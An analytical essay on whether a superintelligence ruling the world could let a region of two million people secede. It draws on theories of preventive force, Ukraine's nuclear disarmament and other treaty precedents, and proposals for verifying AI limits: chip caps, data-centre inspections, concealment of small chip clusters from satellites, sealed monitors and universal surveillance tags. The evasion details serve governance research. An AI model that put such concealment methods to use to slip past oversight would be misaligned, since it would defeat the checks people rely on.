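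Under this distinction, owning a laboratory is like arming, but running an experiment that makes a germ more contagious is like the roulette wheel, because the germ could escape without anyone deciding to release it. The same is true of training a powerful AI that might copy itself to other data centres. So the superintelligence may have to tolerate the region's equipment but could stop some uses of it, even well-intentioned ones.

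Nozick gives less guidance about the two unknown residents who would like to destroy civilization. His rule covers a person's own later decisions, and he deliberately leaves open what should happen when someone's harmless act, such as publishing the plans of bank alarm systems, helps other people do wrong. A laboratory that a murderer could walk into raises the same problem, and locking the door would be a better remedy than preventing the region from leaving.

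Now suppose the region's government plans to release a germ. Nozick would let the superintelligence forbid the purchases and experiments leading up to the release, because they are steps towards a wrong that the government has already chosen. This would meet Walzer's first condition but not his second, since nobody has prepared anything. The superintelligence could cut off the DNA supply or demand an explanation, and waiting in the meantime would hardly increase the danger. Luban's test fits badly because a new state has no record, violent or otherwise.

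A plan to build a weapon purely as a deterrent is harder to judge. The region might reasonably fear that the superintelligence will take back its independence, and Nozick counts self-defence as a respectable motive. But a contagious germ could still escape or be obtained by someone willing to use it. The superintelligence would therefore have good grounds for forbidding such a weapon, whatever the region's government intended, as long as those grounds applied to everyone.

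Finally, suppose the region has begun preparing an attack. If it is raising an army to invade another departed region, Walzer's first two conditions hold, but the third probably doesn't, because the superintelligence could stop the army at the border. If it is growing a contagious germ that it means to release, waiting could be fatal, so all three conditions would be met. Nozick would also allow force in that case. Luban might too, since a government that did this would have shown what kind of state it was.

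Luban and Nozick could disagree about a dangerously careless laboratory. Luban's doctrine covers only threats whose seriousness comes from the target's deliberate actions, because otherwise it would justify too many wars. Nozick's roulette wheel example suggests that others may stop a dangerous process whatever its owner wants. Much of the conflict disappears if stopping the process does not take a war. Luban is writing about invasions and bombing, which kill innocent people. A superintelligence might be able to shut one building's doors and cut its power, and it would need a much weaker reason to do that.

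Luban worries that a permissive rule would make war routine, and a rule that permitted easy, precise and painless interventions could make those routine too. If the superintelligence shut down a laboratory every week, the region would hardly be independent, even if nobody had ever been hurt. The departed regions could also invoke the rule, although they cannot use force as precisely. Two of them could each regard the other's laboratory as a reason to strike first.

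Nozick would extend the duty to compensate to preventive measures against people who have done nothing wrong. He imagines a detention centre for people predicted to be dangerous, with resort hotels and sports facilities so attractive that some people would try to get in. He is not recommending it, and concludes that there is little room, if any, for legitimate preventive restraint. An AI-governed order that kept the region by force might be very like this resort, since its residents could be safe, rich and well entertained but would still be there because of what others feared they might do.

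### How small a chance is enough?

A catastrophe could be so bad that even a very small chance of it seems reason enough to refuse to let a group leave. If it would kill all eight billion people, a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight expected deaths, which is more than most people would accept to let a group have its own government.

But self-government is worth something, and two million people would lose it. Suppose that losing it is as bad for each of them as losing a year of life, and that the average person who dies in the catastrophe loses 40 years. The region's loss is then two million years, equivalent to 50,000 deaths. Counting only these losses, the superintelligence should refuse if leaving adds more than a 1 in 160,000 chance of the catastrophe. If self-government were worth only a day of life to each resident, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 58 million.

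These figures are invented, but they show that the argument from extreme stakes is sometimes sound. A risk of 0.1% a year, as in the earlier example of many departures, is far above both thresholds. If nothing short of refusal could reduce it, the superintelligence should refuse, and the size of the catastrophe would be a good reason. The three-in-a-million risk that Compton would accept before the first atomic test falls between the two thresholds.

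The threshold becomes unworkable when the stakes have no upper limit. If human extinction would also prevent 10,000 times as many future lives, and those lives count equally, the higher threshold falls to about 1 in 1.6 billion. Nobody could show that a region of two million people, a village or even a single university posed a smaller risk than that. A superintelligence that followed this reasoning would forbid almost any independence, whatever the evidence about a particular group.

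Someone who accepts this and says that nobody should be independent would also have to weigh equally small chances that favor independence, as Hanson's complaint about extreme scenarios suggests. It would be very hard to show that the chance of an independent region rescuing humanity from a flawed superintelligence is below 1 in 1.6 billion.

Ignoring every risk below some cutoff would not work either. If a thousand regions each added a risk just under 1 in 160,000, the total would be about 0.6%, which is too high to ignore. Nozick suspects that any cutoff based only on probability will look arbitrary, and that a good theory would base the line on other considerations. One is his question of whether the harm needs a further decision. Another might be whether anyone can describe how the catastrophe would happen and point to evidence that it could. That test would include a leaking laboratory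 but exclude the bare thought that two million people might do something terrible.

The superintelligence could then limit the total risk from all departures. It could avoid favouring whoever applied first by using an idea from Nozick's discussion of restraining dangerous people. If the aim is only to keep the total danger below some level, others can pay some of the candidates to accept restraint, and the candidates will compete to offer the lowest price. Regions that cared little about independence would take the money and stay, making room for those that cared a great deal to leave. But regions that had never wanted to leave would also apply, to collect the payment. On Nozick's principle they should get nothing, since they would be giving nothing up, so the superintelligence would have to work out which regions really wanted to leave.

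## What happened when new states had to accept limits on their weapons?

A superintelligence could also let the region leave under conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons. Governments have set similar conditions for new states, usually in exchange for recognition. In the most complete case, Ukraine became independent in 1991 with thousands of Soviet nuclear warheads on its soil and had sent all of them to Russia by 1996.

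### Breaking away and being recognized

A right to secede does not include a right to be recognized as a state, so other countries can attach conditions to recognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a group that has escaped terrible abuses. Other countries could withhold recognition until the group's leaders give credible assurances that they will respect their own minorities. The leaders have a strong incentive to agree because recognition brings benefits, including an equal part in making international law.

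Timing also helps other countries get a new state to accept limits on its weapons. Before a group breaks away, it often has no government that can make binding promises. After recognition, it has what it wanted, and other countries seldom take recognition back. In between, it controls its territory but still needs recognition, which other countries can withhold without attacking anyone. This pressure is limited because a group can govern itself without being recognized. Somaliland, which broke away from Somalia in 1991, did so for more than thirty years without recognition from any member of the United Nations.

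### The terms of 1991

On 16 December 1991, as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia were breaking up, ministers of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, agreed on guidelines for recognizing new states. Noterdaeme, Mérimée and Hannay (1991) sent the text to the UN Security Council in *Letter dated 17 December 1991*. A new state had to respect democracy and human rights, guarantee minority rights, and accept that borders could change only peacefully and by agreement. It also had to accept "all relevant commitments with regard to disarmament and nuclear non-proliferation".

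The ministers left themselves some freedom by mentioning "political realities", and they soon used it. They invited the Yugoslav republics to apply by 23 December, with an arbitration commission to advise on each application. The commission found that Slovenia and Macedonia met the conditions but that Croatia had not yet done enough for its minorities. In January the Community recognized Slovenia and Croatia, whose president promised to correct the shortfall. Macedonia had to wait because Greece objected to its name. Conditions on recognition are weak when any one country can grant it early. Germany had announced before Christmas that it would recognize Croatia, which left the others little to bargain with.

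The United States set its own terms for the Soviet republics. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) quotes a speech by Secretary of State James Baker four days before the Community's decision. Republics that wanted complete independence were to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons, open their nuclear facilities to international inspectors and control their exports. Under the NPT, five countries may have nuclear weapons and all other members promise not to acquire them.

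According to Budjeryn, nobody in Washington seriously feared that Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan would attack the United States. Two senior officials at first welcomed the scattering of the Soviet arsenal, because it weakened Moscow and might protect the new states' independence. The main worry was precedent, because the NPT's members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty, and new nuclear states would have undermined it. A superintelligence might likewise impose a limit on a region it considered harmless, to keep a rule it needed for others.

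### Whose warheads were they?

Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Budjeryn counts 176 intercontinental missiles carrying 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 shorter-range tactical weapons. Estimates agree on roughly 1,900 long-range weapons but differ on the number of tactical ones. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* gives 2,275, while NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives 2,650 to 4,200. Outsiders would have needed a more precise count to check that every weapon was gone.

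Ukraine had the weapons, but Moscow controlled them. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and the commander of the former Soviet republics' joint forces had the authority to launch them, and underground cables ran from the missile bases to Moscow. In April 1992 the head of a Ukrainian firm that designed guidance systems confirmed to the country's leaders that they could not even install a button to block a launch without Russia's cooperation.

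Ukraine might have overcome this in time. Harvard's Belfer Center holds that it had the scientists and industry to develop what it lacked fairly quickly, and notes that in 1993 many of the units guarding the warheads swore loyalty to Ukraine. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*, an opinion article based on newly released archives, goes further and rejects the idea that Ukraine was technically incapable of operating the weapons. But Volodymyr Horbulin, a former national security adviser from the missile industry, recalled that Ukraine had neither the money nor the time to turn them into an independent deterrent. Budjeryn finds that very few Ukrainian politicians wanted one anyway. They mostly wanted other countries to accept that Ukraine owned the weapons and then compensate it for them.

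In July 1990, more than a year before independence, Ukraine's parliament announced that the country would give up nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Volodymyr Vasylenko, who helped draft the declaration, also reasoned that any Ukrainian nuclear force would have to stay linked to Russia's, so keeping the weapons would prevent Ukraine from fully separating. This reasoning made the later demand for disarmament much easier to accept. The imagined region would probably take the opposite view of its data centre, because giving it up would make the region more dependent on the power it had broken away from.

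### From Lisbon to Budapest

Ukraine could still bargain, because the United States and Russia needed its cooperation. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed START, a treaty to cut their long-range nuclear weapons by up to 40%. Many of the missiles it covered were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which could have refused to admit inspectors. So in May 1992, in Lisbon, the three joined Russia and the United States as full parties to the treaty. In return, they promised to join the NPT without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time", according to the US Department of State's *Lisbon Protocol*. The document also includes letters in which their leaders promised to eliminate the weapons within seven years.

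Kazakhstan ratified START within weeks but put off joining the NPT until December 1993. Budjeryn explains that Kazakhstan's government was watching Ukraine and wanted any concessions Ukraine obtained. A superintelligence that negotiated with regions one at a time would face the same problem, since each region would have a reason to wait and see whether another got a better offer.

Ukraine's parliament ratified START in November 1993 but refused to be bound by the promise to join the NPT unless the country received security guarantees and compensation. Ukraine and Russia had by then failed to settle the matter between themselves, and American negotiators joined the talks, according to Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*. In the *January 14 Trilateral Statement*, Clinton, Kravchuk and Yeltsin (1994) agreed to a staged exchange. Within ten months, Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100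 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads, about a tenth of its long-range total. The United States would advance Russia $60 million towards the work. If either side had cheated, the other could have stopped after losing one instalment, so the exchange required little trust.

Ukraine had wanted guarantees, but received the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), better known as the Budapest Memorandum. In it, Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's borders and would not use force or economic coercion against it, but none of them promised to defend it. They agreed to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if a question arose about any of these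 commitments.

Ukraine's leaders knew how little this was. Budjeryn writes that when parliament voted to join the NPT, it added, as a precaution, that Ukraine would treat an attack on its territory, or economic coercion by a nuclear state, as circumstances that jeopardized its "supreme interests". It took those words from the NPT's article on withdrawal.

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. According to NTI's *Ukraine*, Ukraine accused Russia of violating the agreement both times. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent weapons, which was more than they had promised in Budapest, but they did not send troops to fight.

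People still disagree about whether the bargain was a mistake. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024), drawing on declassified American documents, argues that it served Ukraine's interests. The warheads were deteriorating, and in return Ukraine got fuel that supplied electricity for the next decade, relief from its oil and gas debts, and international standing. The National Interest argues that the assurances proved meaningless. Both claims could be true. In 1994 Ukraine had hyperinflation, needed Western loans and could not launch the missiles, so refusing would have been very risky. Nobody knows whether Ukraine would have had a working deterrent by 2014 if it had refused.

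Ukraine's side of the bargain was harder to reverse than Russia's. Ukraine could not easily get the warheads back once they had gone, but Russia could break its promise at any time, and did so after twenty years.

### Austria and Kosovo

Austria accepted limits on its weapons to end an occupation. American, British, French and Soviet troops had been there since 1945, and under the State Treaty of May 1955 they left within months. In return, Austria agreed never to unite with Germany and not to possess nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, submarines, guided missiles, or guns with a range of more than 30 kilometres. It had also promised the Soviet Union that it would be neutral. Like Ukraine, Austria accepted limits in exchange for full independence, though it was not seceding from anything.

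These limits held for 35 years with little inspection. None of the four powers wanted Austria to become a military asset of the other bloc, so each had a reason to watch for violations. Letting Austria keep an ordinary army also helped. The ban on guided missiles mattered little in 1955, when few armies had them, but by the late 1980s it left Austria flying interceptor jets armed only with cannon. The treaty had no expiry date and allowed changes only by agreement. In 1990, as the Cold War was ending, Austria unilaterally declared the missile ban and several other military clauses obsolete, and none of the four powers objected.

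Kosovo is the closest of these cases in population to the imagined region, with slightly fewer people. In 2007 Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland acting as UN envoy, proposed that it become independent from Serbia under international supervision. Kosovo's security force would have at most 2,500 active members and 800 reservists, with no tanks, heavy artillery or offensive aircraft. Kosovo would also have to renounce union with any other state, which in practice meant Albania. Russia prevented the Security Council from endorsing the plan, but Kosovo committed itself to the terms when it declared independence in February 2008, and the United States and most European governments then recognized it.

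Kosovo could accept such a small force because thousands of NATO-led troops were already there to protect it, while Ukraine had a promise of consultation. The plan also provided for a review of the military limits after five years or more, so Kosovo's leaders could hope the limits would be loosened. International supervision ended in 2012. In 2018 Kosovo's parliament voted to turn the force into an army. NATO's secretary general regretted the timing, but nobody enforced the old limits and the NATO-led troops stayed.

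In both countries, the limits loosened once the fear behind them had faded among the governments that could enforce them, though Serbia still objected strongly to a Kosovan army.

### North Korea and the right to withdraw

Article X of the NPT lets any member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The member must explain these events to the other members and the Security Council, but it does not need their approval.

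North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors had found signs that it was hiding plutonium, it gave notice that it would leave, but suspended the notice one day before it took effect. The next year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and new reactors. That agreement broke down in 2002 over American accusations of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

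One criticism of the NPT is that a member can get most of the way to a bomb while still in the treaty, because it is allowed to run reactors and train physicists. Suppose a weapon takes two years to build and the rules permit the first 21 months of the work. The required three months' notice of withdrawal is then exactly long enough to finish it. On this argument, the notice period should be longer than the remaining work would take, or the rules should forbid more of the work.

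Other governments had enough warning about North Korea, but none was willing to act on it. They had almost four years between the withdrawal and the test, and almost ten more before that, counting from the first notice. They could not agree on what to do, and a war would have put Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery, in terrible danger.

Ukraine had the same right to withdraw, and the terms it attached in 1994 gave it grounds to do so from 2014, but it did not leave that year or in 2022. By then it had no warheads to keep, and it relied on Western governments that would have opposed a Ukrainian bomb. An exit clause seems dangerous mainly when the member can still build the weapon and depends little on the countries that would object.

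### When there is only one guarantor

A superintelligence could remove several of the weaknesses in these arrangements. No rival could undercut its conditions the way Germany undercut the European Community's by recognizing Croatia early. It could also give a departed region a far better guarantee against attack by other departed regions than Ukraine ever had against Russia, because it could stop an invasion at the border. The region would then need weapons less, as Kosovo did with NATO's troops present.

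When Russia attacked Ukraine, Ukraine could turn to the other two guarantors of the Budapest Memorandum, the United States and Britain, for weapons and money. A group whose only guarantor was the superintelligence would have no other guarantor to turn to if the superintelligence attacked it.

The region also could not bargain by delaying, as Ukraine did. Ukraine got reactor fuel that way because the Americans wanted START to take effect. A superintelligence would not need the region's signature, or its permission to look inside a laboratory.

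Making the limits reciprocal would also be difficult. START cut American and Russian missiles along with those in Ukraine, which made the limits look less like a punishment, but a leading member of Ukraine's parliament still called the NPT discriminatory because it lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. A superintelligence could hardly disarm while it remained responsible for everyone's safety. It could, however, apply the same limits to every region that left and to laboratories in the territory it still governed. That would at least show a departing region that the limits were a response to the danger, not to its decision to leave.

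Inspection worked fairly well in the 1990s, partly because missile silos are large and don't move. START's negotiators limited missiles and bombers, and estimated warheads from them, because warheads are much harder to verify. There were still disputes. Ukraine suspended its transfer of tactical weapons in 1992 because it had no proof that Russia was destroying them, and resumed only after the two presidents agreed on a procedure for checking. Skipalskiy, a Ukrainian interviewed by RFE/RL, claims that Russia still kept the observers out of the building. A dangerous AI might be only a file on a computer, so an inspector would have much less to count.

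The limits on the region would also cover things not yet invented. Ukraine knew what it was giving up, and its main task was over when the last warhead left. Austria's treaty is a closer parallel, because it gave the four powers the right to ban weapons that science might later produce. They seem never to have used that right. A superintelligence with the same right would probably use it often, and each new ban would reopen the question of how much independence the region had left.

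A fixed expiry date would not suit such limits well, because a dangerous technology may become cheaper and easier to use over time. The Austrian and Kosovan limits could lapse because political fears had faded, but good relations would not make an engineered disease less dangerous. It would make more sense to end a limit when the defences were good enough. For example, a ban on experiments with a family of germs could lapse once factories could make a vaccine faster than the disease could spread. The region could ask for that test in writing before it left, so that the superintelligence could not keep changing it.

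The superintelligence could even offer the region a version of Article X, under which the region could cancel a limit on, say, five years' notice. North Korea's withdrawal was dangerous because other governments would not risk acting during the warning they had. A superintelligence would have little to fear from acting, so it could spend those five years building defences. The region could do as it liked if the defences were ready in time, but otherwise the superintelligence would have to choose between accepting the danger and breaking its promise. It should therefore offer this only for technologies it was confident it could learn to defend against within the notice period.

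## What would a departed group have to accept to show that it was not building dangerous AI?

Inspectors can't count AIs as they count missiles, so recent proposals for international limits on AI mostly focus on the specialized chips that developers need to train it. A superintelligence could presumably use the same methods on a region that had left its rule, although the proposals are meant for agreements between countries, and some aim to stop anyone from building a superintelligence at all. They still give a good idea of what different exit conditions would detect and what they would miss.

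Suppose the region's data centre holds 2,000 AI chips, each about as powerful as an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

### A promise, a ban or a cap

The least demanding condition is a promise not to build dangerous AI. A promise gives a worried engineer grounds to report her employer, and the region's courts can enforce it if the region turns it into law. But a promise alone provides no way to detect violations. A secret project could go on for years, and a careless laboratory might break the promise without knowing it.

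The region could instead accept a ban on particular technologies, such as AI that designs germs. The ban would catch a company that openly sold a forbidden product or a university that published forbidden research, but not anyone who did the same work in secret, because the chips that run a hospital's software can also train a dangerous AI.

It is also hard to say exactly what to ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on AI development without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. The paper adds that a ban on today's methods alone might encourage researchers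 to develop others that the ban doesn't cover.

A cap on chips is easier to check. Training an AI takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and using more of them generally produces a more capable AI. Scher and colleagues would ban training a new AI with more than 10^24 operations, and would require officials to approve and monitor any training that used more than 10^22. They would also ban keeping a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24.

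The limit of 10^24 is deliberately low, because nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing rules on AI. Only four set a limit on training, and the highest, 10^27, is a thousand times the lowest.

Governments could enforce a cap by registering each new chip at the factory and tracking it to its owner. This is feasible because few companies make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms supply the fast memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

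Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has traced only 15% of them to specific buildings. They think roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. A superintelligence that had run the factories for years would presumably have better records. If it knew where every chip in the region was when the region became independent, it would only have to watch for new ones after that.

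But a cap on the number of chips does not show how they are used. The region could stay within a limit of 2,000 chips and still use all of them to train dangerous AI.

### Inspecting the sites a region declares

The region could also declare its data centre and let inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what large data centres are doing. Security features inside the chips could record their activity, devices on the cables could copy the data that passes between chips, and sensors could measure things like power use. Governments could also protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence agencies.

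If the region reported a list of the jobs its computers ran last month, inspectors could rerun a few on their own machines to check the results. They could then add up how much computing all the jobs should have taken and compare that with the electricity used. If the jobs accounted for only 70% of the electricity, the work of about 600 chips would be missing from the list.

Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies. They expect that a determined government could get around the chip features, cable devices and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers and interviews need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The paper also covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, so the region's data centre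 is near the bottom of its range.

Inspecting declared sites does not reveal undeclared ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding those is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the amount of computing needed for dangerous AI falls. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and its cooling equipment looks unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and uses about as much electricity as a mid-size business, of which there are millions. In one test, a program searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones.

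Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. They also warn that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think that secret data centres are hard enough to find that governments should track the chips instead.

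Surprise inspections would help once somebody suspected a violation. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, and inspectors may demand this up to 20 times a year. A lorry could remove a container of chips well before then, so officials are allowed to watch the site in the meantime and search any vehicle that leaves.

### Staying outside the agreement

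Scher and colleagues' agreement would restrict non-members much more than members. Members could keep large groups of AI chips in monitored sites, but countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips. If members had credible evidence that a country was trying to build a superintelligence, they could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, destroy them with military force.

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable every group of chips above the 16-chip limit, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after that, other countries could use force if it tried to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties, and that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

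A group could leave an AI-governed order and still belong to an agreement of this kind. The region could govern itself, join the agreement and keep its 2,000 chips under inspection. If it refused inspection, it would have to give up nearly all of them. A community that was leaving in order to live without AI would hardly mind, but the region of two million might have to close hospitals. The superintelligence should therefore offer groups a choice of conditions, because some may find it easier to give up their chips than to accept inspection.

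### Why the conditions may tighten

Suppose that training an AI able to design a terrible disease takes 10^26 operations today. Developers keep finding better methods, so the same ability takes fewer operations each year. If the number falls sixfold a year, in five years it will be about 1.3 × 10^22 (10^26 / 6^5), few enough for one H100 chip to perform in a year.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed to do it in a year | What the site would be like |
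|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 8,000 | Nearly large enough for satellites to find |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,300 | Cooling like a hospital's |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 220 | Two or three containers |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 37 | Still above the 16-chip limit |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 6 | Below the 16-chip limit |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1 | A single computer |

The region's 2,000 chips would take four years to train this AI with today's methods, but only eight months with next year's, so the region could become much more dangerous without buying more chips. To keep the training time at four years, the superintelligence would have to cut the region's allowance to about 330 chips after one year and 56 after two. The region could easily accept this condition on independence day, but the shrinking allowance might soon force it to close its data centre.

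The rate of six is very uncertain. It is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which combines the results of many tests into one measure of ability. The paper models ability as *k* × log(operations) + *b*, where *k* is the benefit of more computing and *b* is the quality of the methods. It estimates *k* from three families of models, each of which used the same methods at different sizes, and gets an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The operations needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

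The three families gave very different values of *k*, so the estimates range from no improvement at all to fiftyfold a year. With no improvement, training the dangerous AI would still take 10^26 operations after five years. At fiftyfold a year, a single chip could then train it in less than 15 minutes, which is hard to believe. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, the region would need to run about 33 chips for a year. Whoever sets the exit conditions would have to keep measuring the rate, because no fixed schedule could suit all these possibilities.

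A small or isolated group might also benefit less from better methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) re-examined a 2024 estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period, and added estimates from other studies for the innovations they did not test. At small scales, the total improvement was less than a hundredfold. The biggest advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, helped far more when developers used more computing power. A group with few chips might not notice a valuable new method, because the benefits could look modest in a small experiment.

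This is less reassuring about the region than it seems, because those small experiments used millions of times less computing than one H100 can do in a year. At about 10^22 operations, where the example ends, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of 3,360-fold over the same period, or roughly 2.1-fold a year. If the region's methods improved at that rate, after five years it would still need about 200 chips running for a year. That would give the superintelligence more time, but the limit would still have to come down.

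Isolation would probably slow the region more than its size would, because a superintelligence would discover most of the new methods itself and would not have to publish them. But the region's engineers would leave with everything they already knew, and a single stolen file containing a trained AI could let them skip training. Running a trained AI takes far less computing than training one. Scher and colleagues note that once a dangerous AI exists, controls on training are no longer enough, and that controlling its use would be more invasive.

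They would ban research into more efficient methods to slow the fall in the computing power needed to build dangerous AI. Otherwise, they fear, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough to build it. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor home computers, and they think doing so would be wrong. They are also uneasy about banning research, and they accept that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary equipment could be hard to detect.

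### From computers to people

If one chip were enough to build dangerous AI, the region might have to accept monitoring of every computer it had. Built-in monitors could detect a dangerous program on a phone or a machine in a basement. They would miss an old computer without a monitor, or a biologist who grew a germ by hand. Current proposals do not show how to monitor every computer. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, and Baker and colleagues deliberately avoid small-scale computing.

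Monitoring people could begin with specialists. Scher and colleagues would interview researchers who had worked on forbidden topics, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organizations. They estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The region's proportional share would be about 18 people, so watching them would take little effort. But millions of people worldwide, perhaps tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of AI. If the total were ten million, the region's share would be 2,500, and one of them might be able to build dangerous AI once doing so no longer took great skill.

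Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" is at the far end of the scale. In this scenario, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. AI and human overseers also monitor the officers for abuse.

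Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. At that price, covering the region would cost $280 million a year. The $140 is an assumption about how far prices might fall. Bostrom thinks savings on police, courts and prisons could outweigh the cost of the system. He offers it as an illustration of very intensive surveillance, not as a recommendation.

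The tags would probably catch a resident growing a germ at home, which no inspection of data centres could do. They would be much worse at showing what an AI was doing inside a computer while nobody was touching it. If the region's own government ran the tag system, the system would be useless against a secret government project. The superintelligence would therefore have to run the system, or at least be able to check it, which would leave the region little independence even if residents did not mind wearing the tags.

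### Reporting only violations

A superintelligence might be able to check all this without letting anyone see most of it. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann suggest a decentralized network of automatic monitors that would reveal nothing to humans unless an event met criteria everyone had agreed on in advance. They prefer this to ordinary government surveillance, which tends to lead to abuse, and to letting everybody watch everybody, which would restrain abuse but destroy privacy. They admit the network would be difficult to build.

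William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, made an early attempt to monitor people while protecting their privacy. His system, ThinThread, encrypted data about individuals, and officials could read it only if a judge found probable cause to connect the person with a serious crime. The programme ended just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it. Such protections are of little use if the people in charge can remove them when they are frightened.

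A sealed device in the region's data centre could examine every job and send out one message a day, either "violation" or "no violation". The superintelligence would learn nothing else about the region's patients or companies. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for their cable devices, which both sides would inspect before use and which could analyse the data confidentially.

One word a day could still reveal a great deal if the superintelligence could choose what the device looked for. Twenty-one yes-or-no questions can identify any one of two million people, because 2^21 is about 2.1 million. So the region would have to settle the list of violations before it left and approve any later change. This could cause trouble as training became more efficient, because the superintelligence would have good reasons to keep adding to the list.

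The device would also make mistakes. If the data centre ran 10,000 jobs a day and the device wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise ten false alarms a day. An inspector who looked into each of them would read much of what the device was supposed to keep private. A second device of a different design could check the flagged jobs first. If it was equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, a false alarm would get past both only about once every 100 days. But both might well wrongly flag an unusual but harmless piece of medical research.

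Even then, the two sides would not be equally able to check on each other. Scher and Thiergart warn that verification methods that can withstand highly capable AI may be very difficult to build. This is less of a problem for the superintelligence, because it would be inspecting people with much weaker AI. But it is serious for the region, whose engineers might be unable to tell whether the device was secretly sending out more than one word. They could insist on a device simple enough for them to understand and build themselves.

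But a superintelligence might be able to learn the region's secrets without the device, by working out what the computers were doing from their electricity use and the heat coming off the roof. The region would then have little control over what the superintelligence knew, and would have to rely on its promise not to use the knowledge for anything else.

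## Do such conditions leave a right to secede worth having?

If a region must rely on a promise from the government it has just left, its people may wonder what they gained by leaving. Their gain depends on which powers they wanted for themselves, because different exit conditions take away different powers.

### What each condition takes away

A self-governing people makes and enforces its own laws, defends itself, decides who and what may enter its territory, and chooses what its scientists study. Its members have some privacy from outsiders, and no outside power supervises its government. A region can lose some of these and keep the rest. The table gives a rough judgement of what the region of two million would lose under four conditions, from a ban that its own courts enforce to the tags with cameras and microphones that Bostrom describes.

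| Part of self-government | Ban on named technologies | Chip limit with inspections | Monitoring of researchers and all computers | Tags on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making law | Loses a few subjects | Loses a few subjects | Loses most science policy | Keeps most of it on paper |
| Enforcing law | Keeps it | Shares it at the data centre | Shares it wherever there are computers | Mostly loses it |
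| Defence | Loses some weapons | Loses some weapons | Loses most military secrets | Loses all military secrets |
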